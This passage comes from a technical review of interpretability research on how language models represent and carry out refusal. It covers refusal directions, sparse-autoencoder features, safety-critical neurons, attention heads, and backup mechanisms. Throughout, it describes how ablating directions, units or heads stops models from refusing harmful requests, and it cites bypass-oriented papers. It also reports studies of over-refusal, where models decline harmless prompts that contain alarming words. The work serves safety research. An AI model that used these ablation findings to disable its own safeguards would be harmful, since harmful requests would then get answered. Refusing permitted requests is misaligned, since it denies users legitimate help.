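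If most refusal latents belonged to one causal core, each removal should have affected both kinds of refusal. The two kinds may be less separate than it appears from the numbers, though. When the model stopped refusing questions about itself, it mostly gave softer deflections instead and disclosed little more than before. The researchers tested no more than 20 prompts of each kind, and backup features could have hidden some shared effects.

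The result also depends on depth. When Khindkar and Povarova repeated the experiment at layer 31 of 42, removing the harmful-request latents affected both kinds of refusal. At that layer, the most prominent of these latents related to apologies and warnings. Khindkar and Povarova favour an explanation with two separate circuits, partly because the effects of the two sets of latents vary differently with depth. Two early routes that join in a shared later step would explain the results at least as well.

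### Common features across types of harm

The evidence for a shared core is stronger when all the requests are harmful. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied seven categories of harm, including fraud, physical harm and adult content, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the ten latents in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. From the combined set, they chose the 20 latents for each category with the largest estimated effect on the first word of a refusal.

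All seven categories shared seven of their 20 latents in Gemma and ten in Llama. This is far more than chance would produce. Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers give 260 candidates, and seven random sets of 20 would almost never share even one latent. But the method favours shared latents, because every candidate had to resemble a single refusal direction.

The researchers then multiplied the activations of either the common or the category-specific latents by a negative number, holding the other group at its original values. Suppressing the common latents led to more harmful answers in every category, and had a greater effect than suppressing a category's own specific latents. In Gemma, the seven common latents had a greater effect than the other 13. In Llama, suppressing the specific latents did little by itself.

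This comes closer to testing for a shared pathway than cosine comparisons do, because the same small set of latents affects refusals in all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues suggest that category-specific latents detect particular harms and affect refusal through the shared ones. Some latents, including those for violence, legal terms and consequences, occur in several categories but not all, so the sharing seems to be a matter of degree.

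### Would a cost-saving learner produce this pattern?

A core with a tail is broadly what a learner that minimizes cost should produce when responses partly overlap, as in the earlier cost example, but the expected reduction in cost is modest. If the 11 responses were as similar as Joad and colleagues' directions, with a uniform cosine of 0.55, the minimum cost would be about 9.2, compared with 11 for separate routes and 3.3 for identical responses. Efficiency therefore favors merging different types of harm, whose directions are more alike, over merging safety refusals with replies such as "I don't understand the question". The experiments roughly follow this pattern. Yeo and colleagues found common latents with strong effects across harms, while Khindkar and Povarova could partly separate harmful requests from questions about the model.

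Whether reasons for refusing share a representation also seems to depend on whether the model has learned to refuse for those reasons. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied impossible mathematics and programming questions in 11 models. A single direction separated these from answerable questions very well, but its average cosine with the safety refusal direction was only 0.09. The models almost never used refusal language for impossible questions and often gave a wrong answer instead. Recognising a reason to decline is evidently not enough to activate the refusal pathway, which counts against the idea that all reasons for refusing share a representation regardless of how the model responds to them.

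The main difficulty is that other explanations also predict a core with a tail. A concept of harm learned in pretraining could supply the core, and features for particular topics could supply the tail. A shared way of phrasing refusals could also make the directions overlap. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models stayed about as safe on jailbreak-style tests when their training replies gave reasons for declining but no refusal statement, so a stock refusal statement is not essential for safe behaviour.

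## Does the shared direction stand for harm or for refusal?

The models that Arditi and colleagues tested mostly refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the direction that separates the two groups could stand for either harm or refusal. If a model represents requests for a forged prescription and for a computer virus in the same way because both are harmful, the direction may be a general concept that is useful for much more than refusing. But the two representations may become similar only at the point where the refusal is produced. The direction may then just reflect the common response, which fits efficient laziness more naturally.

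### Two readings a few tokens apart

Separating harm from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such exceptions for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token that the chat format adds after it. At each point they computed one average activation for refused harmful prompts and another for answered harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to.

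At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless prompts that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, these exceptions grouped by whether the model refused them. Some of them came from different datasets than the other prompts, so writing style could have affected the result, but it would not easily explain why the same prompts grouped differently a few tokens later.

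The template tokens evidently help the models refuse. Without them, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. The models still refused most of these requests, so the decision to refuse can form without the template tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then took the difference in means at each point to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts raised the refusal rate to as much as 94 per cent, and adding the refusal direction raised it to as much as 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

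This low cosine is weak evidence that the directions stand for different things. Both come from much the same contrast between prompts, but measured at different tokens, and activations at a template token may differ from those at an ordinary word for many reasons. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction. The team at first concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but withdrew the claim after finding that over-refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words had exaggerated the difference.

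The cosine also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fitted both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They were most alike around layer 12, where they nearly shared one axis, and were almost at right angles at layer 27. The paper reports a similar structure in five model families. Arditi and colleagues took their direction for the closely related Llama-3 8B from layer 12, where a harm direction and a refusal direction may differ little.

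### The inversion test

Zhao and colleagues also designed a test in which recognising harm and declining should lead to different answers. After each instruction they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Greater recognition of harm should make the model answer "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to decline alone should make it answer "No".

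The inversion test is more informative than a cosine. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse an ordinary request is h + r, where h is how harmful the request seems and r is a general readiness to decline. In the inversion test, its tendency to answer "Certainly" is h − r. Raising h by 1 therefore has the same effect as raising r by 1 on ordinary requests, but the opposite effect in the test. The cosine between two directions doesn't show which quantity each one raises, because two directions at right angles could both raise h or both raise r.

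In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question.

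The test gives good evidence that the directions have different effects, but the refusal direction may still contain some information about harm. In the example, a direction that raises h by 1 and r by 2 would increase ordinary refusals by 3 and lower the tendency to say "Certainly" by 1. It would look like a pure refusal direction even though a third of its effect on ordinary requests comes from harm.

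Zhao and colleagues also applied the two edits at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had little effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the template tokens just before the answer. The refusal direction may have acted mainly by making the word "No" more likely. A further experiment partly addresses this difference. They fitted directions at several tokens from the end of the instruction onwards and applied all of them before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token changed the model's judgement most.

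Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the inversion test on two other models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of the replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama-3.1 8B it first appeared to reverse 23 per cent, but in a comparison with random directions of the same length it reversed none and pushed replies towards "safe". The evidence from this test is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama models.

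### Does recognising harm cause refusal?

If a model recognises harm before it refuses, weakening the recognition should weaken the refusal. Yeo and colleagues tested this using SAE latents they had found for seven categories of harm. They suppressed the latents specific to each category and measured activity at the template tokens in the latents common to all seven. That activity fell by 48 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 51 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing a random set of latents 100 times larger lowered it by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as many refusals do, also fell much more than it did with the random set.

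Yeo and colleagues call the latents specific to particular harm categories harm features and the ones common across categories refusal features. Under this sorting, a general feature for harm, active in all seven categories, would have counted as a refusal feature. The experiment shows that features for particular harms feed into a shared set, which supports a shared pathway, but that set could represent harm, refusal or some of each.

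*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pretrained models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat versions. Probes detected harm best in the output of the attention blocks (which move information between tokens), especially in early layers. To locate refusal, the researchers measured how much each block raised the score of words typical of refusals relative to words typical of compliance. In the chat models, MLP layers near the end of the network raised this relative score most.

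They then changed the attention output in earlier layers, which shifted the refusal score. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of the shift, so the later layers seem to carry part of the effect. The exact timing is less certain, because Weng and colleagues obtained the word scores by applying the model's final output step to earlier activations. Such a score would hardly change if the model had made a decision but not yet turned it into a preference for certain words.

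The same measurements gave a clearer contrast in six reasoning models. Harm stayed detectable while the models wrote out their reasoning, but the preference for refusal words stayed weak until the answer began.

Other studies have found that models can recognise harm without refusing. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and found conditions in which refusal largely disappeared while a probe could still detect harm almost as well as before. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that once the components responsible for refusal were disabled, strengthening the recognition of harm did not restore refusals. This is good evidence that recognising harm is not sufficient for refusal, although amplifying a direction far beyond its usual range may not imitate ordinary recognition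 well.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, likewise argue that the single refusal direction mixes two processes, detecting harm and carrying out a refusal. They report better control over refusal when they treat the two separately. On its own, this result is weaker evidence for two processes, because a second direction gives an experimenter more control whatever it represents.

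### What does refusal depend on in the prompt?

A model might recognise harm by drawing on its wider moral knowledge or on something narrower. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 7B with 42 matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Copying activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the other shifted the model along its refusal direction. He then copied only the part of the activation that lay along a set of moral directions, which he had obtained by comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones.

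Copying only the 16 moral directions reproduced 24 per cent of the full effect on refusal, so about three-quarters of the effect came from outside those directions. A similar partial copy reproduced 66 per cent of the effect on the model's moral judgements. A single harm direction reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm and not on moral content in general. The evidence is weaker for the first claim than for the second, because the harm direction leaves about two-thirds of the effect unexplained. The contrast with moral judgement is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval around his main estimate of 21 percentage points runs from −7 to 39. He measured movement along the refusal direction, not actual refusals, and in a separate test of severity OLMo-3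 refused only about 17 per cent of the most harmful requests.

The pattern also differs between models. The table gives the percentage of the full effect that each partial copy reproduced.

| Model | Refusal, moral directions | Moral judgement, moral directions | Refusal, harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 24 | 66 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 66 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 85 | 79 | 59 |

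In Llama, refusal seems to draw on moral content about as broadly as moral judgement does. The Qwen result is unclear because it comes from only 19 pairs. The choice of layer also matters. The Llama figures come from layer 12, where OLMo-3 scored 43 per cent for refusal and 53 per cent for judgement.

The results for the fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B, are only correlational. While it was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. The harm direction had a projection of only 0.18 onto the moral directions, so it lay largely outside them.

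A removal experiment supports the result for Llama. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1 8B, the model's accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while removing random directions of matched size left it at about 75. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 7B, removing the refusal direction changed moral judgement no more than removing random directions did. The Llama direction came from layer 13, close to where Chua and colleagues found harm and refusal nearly merged. Removing it may therefore have taken out some of what the model uses to recognise wrongdoing.

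### Could the direction track the manner of the text?

A forum post argues that the refusal direction mostly reflects register, the manner in which a text is written, rather than danger. The post derives a direction from 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. It then tests the direction on 20 sets of four sentences. Each set has a harmful and a neutral topic, such as making a bomb and making a candle, with each topic written as a command and as a statement. A sentence's position along the direction depended far more on whether it was a command or a statement than on whether it was harmful.

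This is a useful warning about confounds, but weak evidence about the direction that Arditi and colleagues studied. Both of their prompt groups were instructions, so a difference between commands and statements is unlikely to explain their result. The post's author derived a direction from a small set of stock phrases and did not test whether adding or removing that direction changed refusals. The author also averaged activations over whole sentences, which would make grammar prominent. A second direction, built from matched pairs of harmful and neutral commands, also varied more with register than with harm, but this may only mean that register strongly affects activations in general.

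Experiments with better-matched prompts suggest that models represent harm separately from wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used harmful and harmless prompts so similar that a classifier using only surface features scored 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A probe inside Falcon-Mamba 7B, a language model without attention, scored 0.95. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a small Qwen model still refused every harmful prompt after the researchers removed the alarming words.

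Wording does affect refusals of harmless requests. The same Qwen model refused 59 per cent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words and 8 per cent of those that didn't. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces some over-refusals to innocent phrases that occurred in harmful training examples. In a model's activations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to these phrases than the ones it answered were.

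It is less clear how such wording leads to refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model still represented the harmless prompts it refused as harmless at the end of the instruction, so the wording may trigger refusal without the model recognizing harm. Weng and colleagues found that over-refused prompts scored higher for harm than harmless prompts the model answered, though lower than typical harmful ones. Both findings can hold if the wording raises the harm score but leaves the prompt closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that one direction captured refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while the directions for over-refusal varied with the task. Models may therefore refuse harmless requests through several mechanisms.

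### Where do different requests converge?

Models represent requests on different topics more similarly at the template tokens than at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues fitted separate directions for each category of harm in Qwen2. For the category covering hate, harassment and violence, the harmfulness direction had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of other categories, while the refusal direction averaged 0.89. Part of this difference may come from the tokens themselves. In four other models, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the token where refusal forms, far fewer than at ordinary words. Directions fitted in so few dimensions could look alike even without a common cause.

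The inversion test gives causal evidence that categories of harm partly share a representation when the model recognises harm, some much more than others. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made Qwen2 classify every prompt in that category as harmless. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect on those prompts, but subtracting the direction for political campaigning made Qwen2 classify only 32 per cent of them as harmless. With the average direction over all categories, the figure was 52 per cent.

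*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model's detection of harm was shared across languages in the middle layers, where a probe was least accurate at identifying the language of the text. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and was much larger in the late layers. This result again depends on cosines, and it comes from one model.

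The evidence for sharing is therefore strongest at the refusal stage, where removing one direction stopped most refusals across topics in the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. The causal evidence for a shared recognition of harm is narrower. It is most convincing in Qwen2 7B, where the sharing is partial, with some support in Qwen2.5 14B and OLMo-3 7B. In the Llama 3 family, the two stages overlap in the middle layers and the inversion results conflict, so it is not yet clear how much the representations of different requests converge before the model begins to refuse.

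## Is refusal held in a few parts of the network or spread across it?

If refusals of different requests share a signal by the time the model replies, some set of components must produce it, but the signal's direction doesn't show how many. The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so if an activation extends 10 units along the refusal direction, one component could have contributed all 10, or a hundred could have contributed 0.1 each. Removing the direction would erase the signal in either case. The components that read the direction and turn it into a refusal could also be few or many.

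Researchers have looked for these components among neurons, attention heads and whole layers. An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention block, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

### Safety-critical units

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, the published version of their 2024 proposal, Li and Kim (2026) argue that choosing between complying and refusing is simple enough to need few components. They scored each unit (a neuron or channel) separately on its importance for safety and for ordinary usefulness. A unit scores highly if its activation varies a lot across the relevant prompts and its outgoing weights are large. They then removed the "safety-critical" units, those whose safety score most exceeded their usefulness score.

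The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model did not refuse, and its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks, before and after the removal.

| Model | Units removed | Not refused, no system prompt | Not refused, with system prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 18 → 84 | 3 → 19 | 58.3 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 29 → 93 | 2 → 80 | 61.2 → 57.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 17 → 91 | 12 → 34 | 66.2 → 63.3 |

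General damage is an unlikely explanation, because removing a much larger group of low-scoring units hardly weakened refusal in any of the models. With a system prompt, Llama 2 kept most of its refusals, both here and when Arditi and colleagues removed its refusal direction. This makes it more likely that the prompt gives the model another way to refuse.

However, the 1.3 per cent figure measures how much of the refusal mechanism can be separated from the model's other abilities, not the size of the whole mechanism. Suppose one unit scores 0.9 for both safety and usefulness, and another scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for usefulness. Only the second counts as safety-critical, because its two scores are far apart, even though the first matters more to safety. Li and Kim classify about 71 per cent of Llama 2's units as serving both purposes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 per cent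 still amounts to thousands of neurons.

In a second experiment, Li and Kim tested whether freezing these units would preserve refusal during further training, since training on harmless data often makes a model refuse less. They froze the safety-critical units and the mixed units that ranked closest to them, about 7 per cent of Llama 2 in total, and trained the rest of the model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Unsafe answers on one benchmark rose from 2.4 to 12.1 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent when nothing was frozen. Freezing all the mixed units as well kept the figure to 7.9 per cent. Freezing helped much less in Llama 3, where 30.7 per cent of answers were unsafe with the smaller freeze and 33.9 per cent with none.

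This modestly supports the view that refusal is held in a few parts of the network. Protection improved as Li and Kim froze more mixed units, which should not have happened if the safety-critical units held refusal by themselves. The exact choice of units also mattered less than one might expect. When they enlarged a set of neurons chosen by another team's method to 6.3 per cent of the model, freezing it kept unsafe answers on the same benchmark to 12.4 per cent, though it did worse on a second benchmark. The test is imperfect, because a frozen unit still receives altered inputs from the parts that keep learning.

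### Attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the attention heads in four chat models by how much of their output lay along the refusal direction. Disabling the highest-ranked heads made the models noticeably less safe. In one example, Llama 3 refused a request but answered it when 50 of its 1,024 heads were disabled. In Llama 2, certain heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts.

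The ranking ignores sign, so it can include heads that make refusal less likely. Silencing more heads also caused wider damage. With 150 heads silenced, 36 per cent of Qwen 7B's replies said it was not sure what the user meant, and at around 200 the models' answers became very short or incoherent. Huang and colleagues made safety depend on more heads by switching heads off at random during training, so it does not have to be concentrated in a few.

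*SafeSeek* (2026) describes earlier work that also found safety concentrated in a small subset of heads. Its score averages the drop in the probability of refusal when a head is removed, and counts any rise as zero. A head whose removal lowers the probability by 0.1 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.1 on the other half would score 0.05, even though its average effect is zero. Noise alone can therefore make a head look slightly important.

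Heads may also specialise by reason for refusing. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the signal specific to unanswerable questions weakened that signal much more than removing random heads did.

Attack-oriented papers report results on both sides. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that one neuron can be enough to control refusal, while *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no single attention head that one small model needed for refusal.

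### The components that read the direction

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what happens after a refusal vector enters the residual stream. They estimated how much of the steering effect passes through each connection from one component's output to a later component's input. In three models, 8 to 11 per cent of the connections from the steering layer onwards recovered 85 per cent of the effect. That was 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma 2 2B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen3 8B. The other connections recovered almost nothing by themselves.

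In Gemma and Llama 3.2 3B, researchers compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors found by training. The vectors were not very similar, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more. Connections found for one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect.

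This is good evidence for a shared later step, and another reason not to infer separate mechanisms from a low cosine similarity. The evidence is limited because all the vectors entered at the same layer and had the same purpose, and an artificial signal may not take exactly the same route as an ordinary refusal.

The connections mostly affected what the attention heads copied and had little effect on which tokens they copied from. When Cheng and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, steering lost only about 9 per cent of its performance. They could also set 85 to 96 per cent of a steering vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, that would leave roughly 160 to 610 nonzero entries. The signal is therefore less evenly spread than the hypothetical direction with 1/64 in every entry, but it still involves many axes.

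### Why removing one part can mislead

Most of this evidence comes from removing components, which is unreliable when one component can make up for the loss of another. For example, a network might add the outputs of two paths, A and B, and refuse when the total exceeds 2. The table shows the total for three ways of arranging the paths.

| Arrangement | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
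|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does all the work | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A does the work, B makes up any shortfall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A and B supply 3 each | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If path A normally supplies the whole refusal signal and path B is a backup that takes over only when A is removed, removing either path alone changes nothing. Someone who tested the paths one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The model can also keep refusing after either removal if the two paths contribute equally, so counting refusals can't distinguish a backup from a shared load. Measuring the total signal can, because removing one path halves it only when both contribute. To reveal A's normal role, the experimenter could remove A while holding B at its usual output of 0, which brings the total to 0.

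Testing components in combination would also help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs.

Compensation of this kind does occur in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes more than replaced what was lost.

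A component can compensate for a loss without detecting it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components normally counteracted these neurons, and this opposition shrank roughly in proportion as the researchers weakened the neurons' signal. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal instead.

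Suppose a main component adds 6 to the refusal signal, a counteracting component subtracts a third of what the main component adds, and the rest of the network adds 1. The total is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. If the main component is removed, the counteracting component has nothing to subtract and the total is 1. The signal falls by only 4, although the main component had been adding 6. Nobody has shown that refusal works this way, but *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small fraction of attention heads in reasoning models whose output, according to a probe, worked against refusal.

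Removing a component can also exaggerate its importance. Ahmad and colleagues put every edit on a scale where +1 is a component's normal value on a prompt and −1 is its value on a matched prompt of the opposite class. For a neuron at 8 on a harmful prompt and 6 on a harmless one, the midpoint is 7 and each unit on the scale is worth 1. Setting the neuron to zero therefore puts it at −7, far below its harmless value of −1. For this reason, experiments that silence heads or neurons may make refusal look more concentrated than it is.

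### Features that stay silent until others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for backups in refusal itself, using SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features whose removal stopped the refusal. They found one for about 33 per cent of the prompts in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama. Removing the same number of random active features almost never stopped the refusal.

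Across all prompts, the search returned 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. This does not show that refusal is more concentrated in Llama, because the researchers considered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma but only about ten in Llama, whose output soon broke down.

Many of these features, including 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Removing all the selected features stopped refusal on about 280 prompts in Gemma and about 600 in Llama. Removing only the active ones stopped it on 103 and 372, even though removing an inactive feature should make no difference. The researchers concluded that removing the active features had activated some of the inactive ones, which then helped to restore refusal. They call these "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads.

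The numbers are consistent with a backup mechanism, but the features switched on in a puzzling place. In Llama, 74 per cent of the silent features became active on tokens in the system part of the prompt, about 97 per cent of them on the token that marks the start of the text. These models process text from left to right, so activation at the first token cannot depend on the request that follows, and a feature active only there can't be responding to harm. Such a feature may still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to that position, but its activation could also be a side effect of editing the model's activations.

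The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better because its silent features became active on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers forced these features to high values on the first token, Gemma called meditation harmful and, at even higher values, refused to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced only garbled hints of refusal.

Prakash and colleagues also looked for features that interact with the ones they had already found. In Llama, removing only the additional features stopped 330 of 372 refusals. It also switched off some of the original features and reduced the activity of the rest by 81 per cent. This looks more like a chain in which the additional features drive the original ones than like two groups that back each other up, because removing one of two backups should have had little effect. In Gemma, the same removal stopped just 8 refusals.

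### Redundancy across layers

The replication on Llama 3.1 8B, in which leaving out layer 12 made no difference, used only 100 harmful test prompts. When the author removed each layer's own direction, 3 replies matched a list of refusal phrases. Skipping layer 12 left 2 matches, and removing the layer 12 direction from every layer left 3. The author read the replies and found that the matches were false alarms in the two treatments that covered every layer.

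Refusal rates were at or near zero in every test, so they could differ very little. But a score based on the model's next-token predictions fell to −3.67 with the layer 12 direction and only to about −1 with the separate directions, whether or not layer 12 was included.

Leaving out layer 12 is also a weak test of what that layer contributes. Its output stays in the residual stream, so removing a similar direction at layer 13 would erase most of the refusal signal it added. The experiment shows that an experimenter can remove the signal at many depths, but not that many layers produce it independently.

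### Are learned skills usually spread out?

Evidence from outside refusal suggests that ordinary training does not gather a skill into a separate set of parts. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on two groups of puzzles about whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one group, keeping just enough to recover that skill with brief retraining. Often the network could also recover part of the other skill, so the two overlapped. The amount of overlap depended on the random starting weights.

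In Llama 3.2 1B, Michaud and colleagues removed the components that seemed least relevant to predicting Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, the model did no better than one with random components removed. They argue that nothing pushes a network to keep a skill in particular neurons unless the training objective rewards doing so.

This makes it reasonable to assume by default that refusal is spread widely across the network, but it does not contradict Li and Kim's results. Predicting Python code uses much more of a model than declining a request does, and retraining can repair damage that would otherwise be visible. Li and Kim measured refusal immediately after removing units, and the effect depended heavily on which units they removed.

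### Does redundancy count against efficient laziness?

It depends on what training economises on. In the earlier cost example, one shared unit read 16 topics with weight ½ and wrote the refusal vector with weight 2, at a cost of 4. Four identical units could do the same job, each reading every topic with weight ¼ and writing with weight 1. Each would supply a quarter of the output and cost

½(16 × 1/16 + 1²) = 1,

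for a total of 4. Weight decay therefore has no preference between one unit and four copies of it. What it penalises is having many distinct signals, which is why 16 separate routes cost 16.

Suppose four units each carry a copy of the refusal signal and contribute 0.25 to its total strength, and the network refuses when the total exceeds 0.6. It will still refuse after losing one copy, which leaves 0.75, but not after losing two, which leaves 0.5. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would therefore find no single necessary unit, even if the network had only one refusal signal and had learned it as efficiently as possible.

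A different penalty would favour fewer parts. Michaud and colleagues added up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, without squaring them. This penalty is √8 ≈ 2.8 for the single unit and 4√2 ≈ 5.7 for the four copies. When they trained their puzzle networks with it, they could remove more neurons without losing the skill they wanted to keep. Standard weight decay doesn't favour fewer parts, so efficient laziness doesn't predict that refusal will occupy only a few neurons or heads.

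Idle backups are harder to reconcile with efficient laziness. If a component normally contributes nothing, training does nothing to maintain it, and weight decay would gradually shrink its weights. It could survive if it had another use. Many of Prakash and colleagues' silent features may have one, since their descriptions often concern punctuation or programming. Counterweights also look wasteful, because one component writes more than the network needs and another cancels part of it. But Ahmad and colleagues found the same opposition in the base versions of their four models, so safety training is not needed to explain it.

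Redundancy would count most against efficient laziness if each topic had a different set of components. Huang and colleagues found evidence against this, since certain heads ranked highly for every harmful prompt. However, they ranked heads against a single refusal direction, which favours heads that serve many topics.

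## Did fine-tuning build the shared pathway or find it already there?

If the same attention heads help refuse every harmful request, they may have done something similar before safety fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have built the shared pathway from scratch, or it could have connected concepts of harm that the model learned in pretraining to a new response. Pretraining could also have taught the model to refuse already, in which case fine-tuning only made refusals more frequent.

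Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by comparing a chat model with its base model, the pretrained version before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only connected an existing representation of harm to refusal, the base model should represent harm but rarely refuse because of it. If fine-tuning strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, the base model should already refuse, and through the same direction as the chat model.

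### The wrapper view

Earlier research on fine-tuning gave some reason to expect that it adds few new mechanisms. Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks and found that this mostly added a thin "wrapper" around abilities the models already had. Abilities that seemed to have vanished came back after a little further training. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that preference training against toxic language left the vectors that promote toxic text in place and taught the model offsets that bypassed them, according to the summary in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, extended the idea to chat, proposing that pretraining already teaches models to understand and address instructions. To test this, they designed a form of fine-tuning that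 leaves the instructions out.

Refusal is a harder case for the wrapper view, because it may be a new response rather than an old ability that fine-tuning hides or reveals. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* favoured refined circuits over new ones in a footnote, but there it also assumed that refusal develops only in fine-tuning. Both can be true if fine-tuning attaches a new response to old concepts. More generally, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) write in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that there is still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing capabilities.

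### Refusals before safety training

*Base LLMs refuse too* tested the assumption that refusal begins with fine-tuning. The researchers formatted 100 harmful instructions as conversations between a user and an assistant, then gave them to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the instructions and their chat versions refused 90 per cent. Both groups refused about 3 per cent of harmless instructions, so the base models were already selective.

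The exact rate means little, because small changes to the prompt can greatly alter a base model's output. Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant layout. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help. Du and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 21 per cent for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, measured 4 per cent on a different set of harmful prompts.

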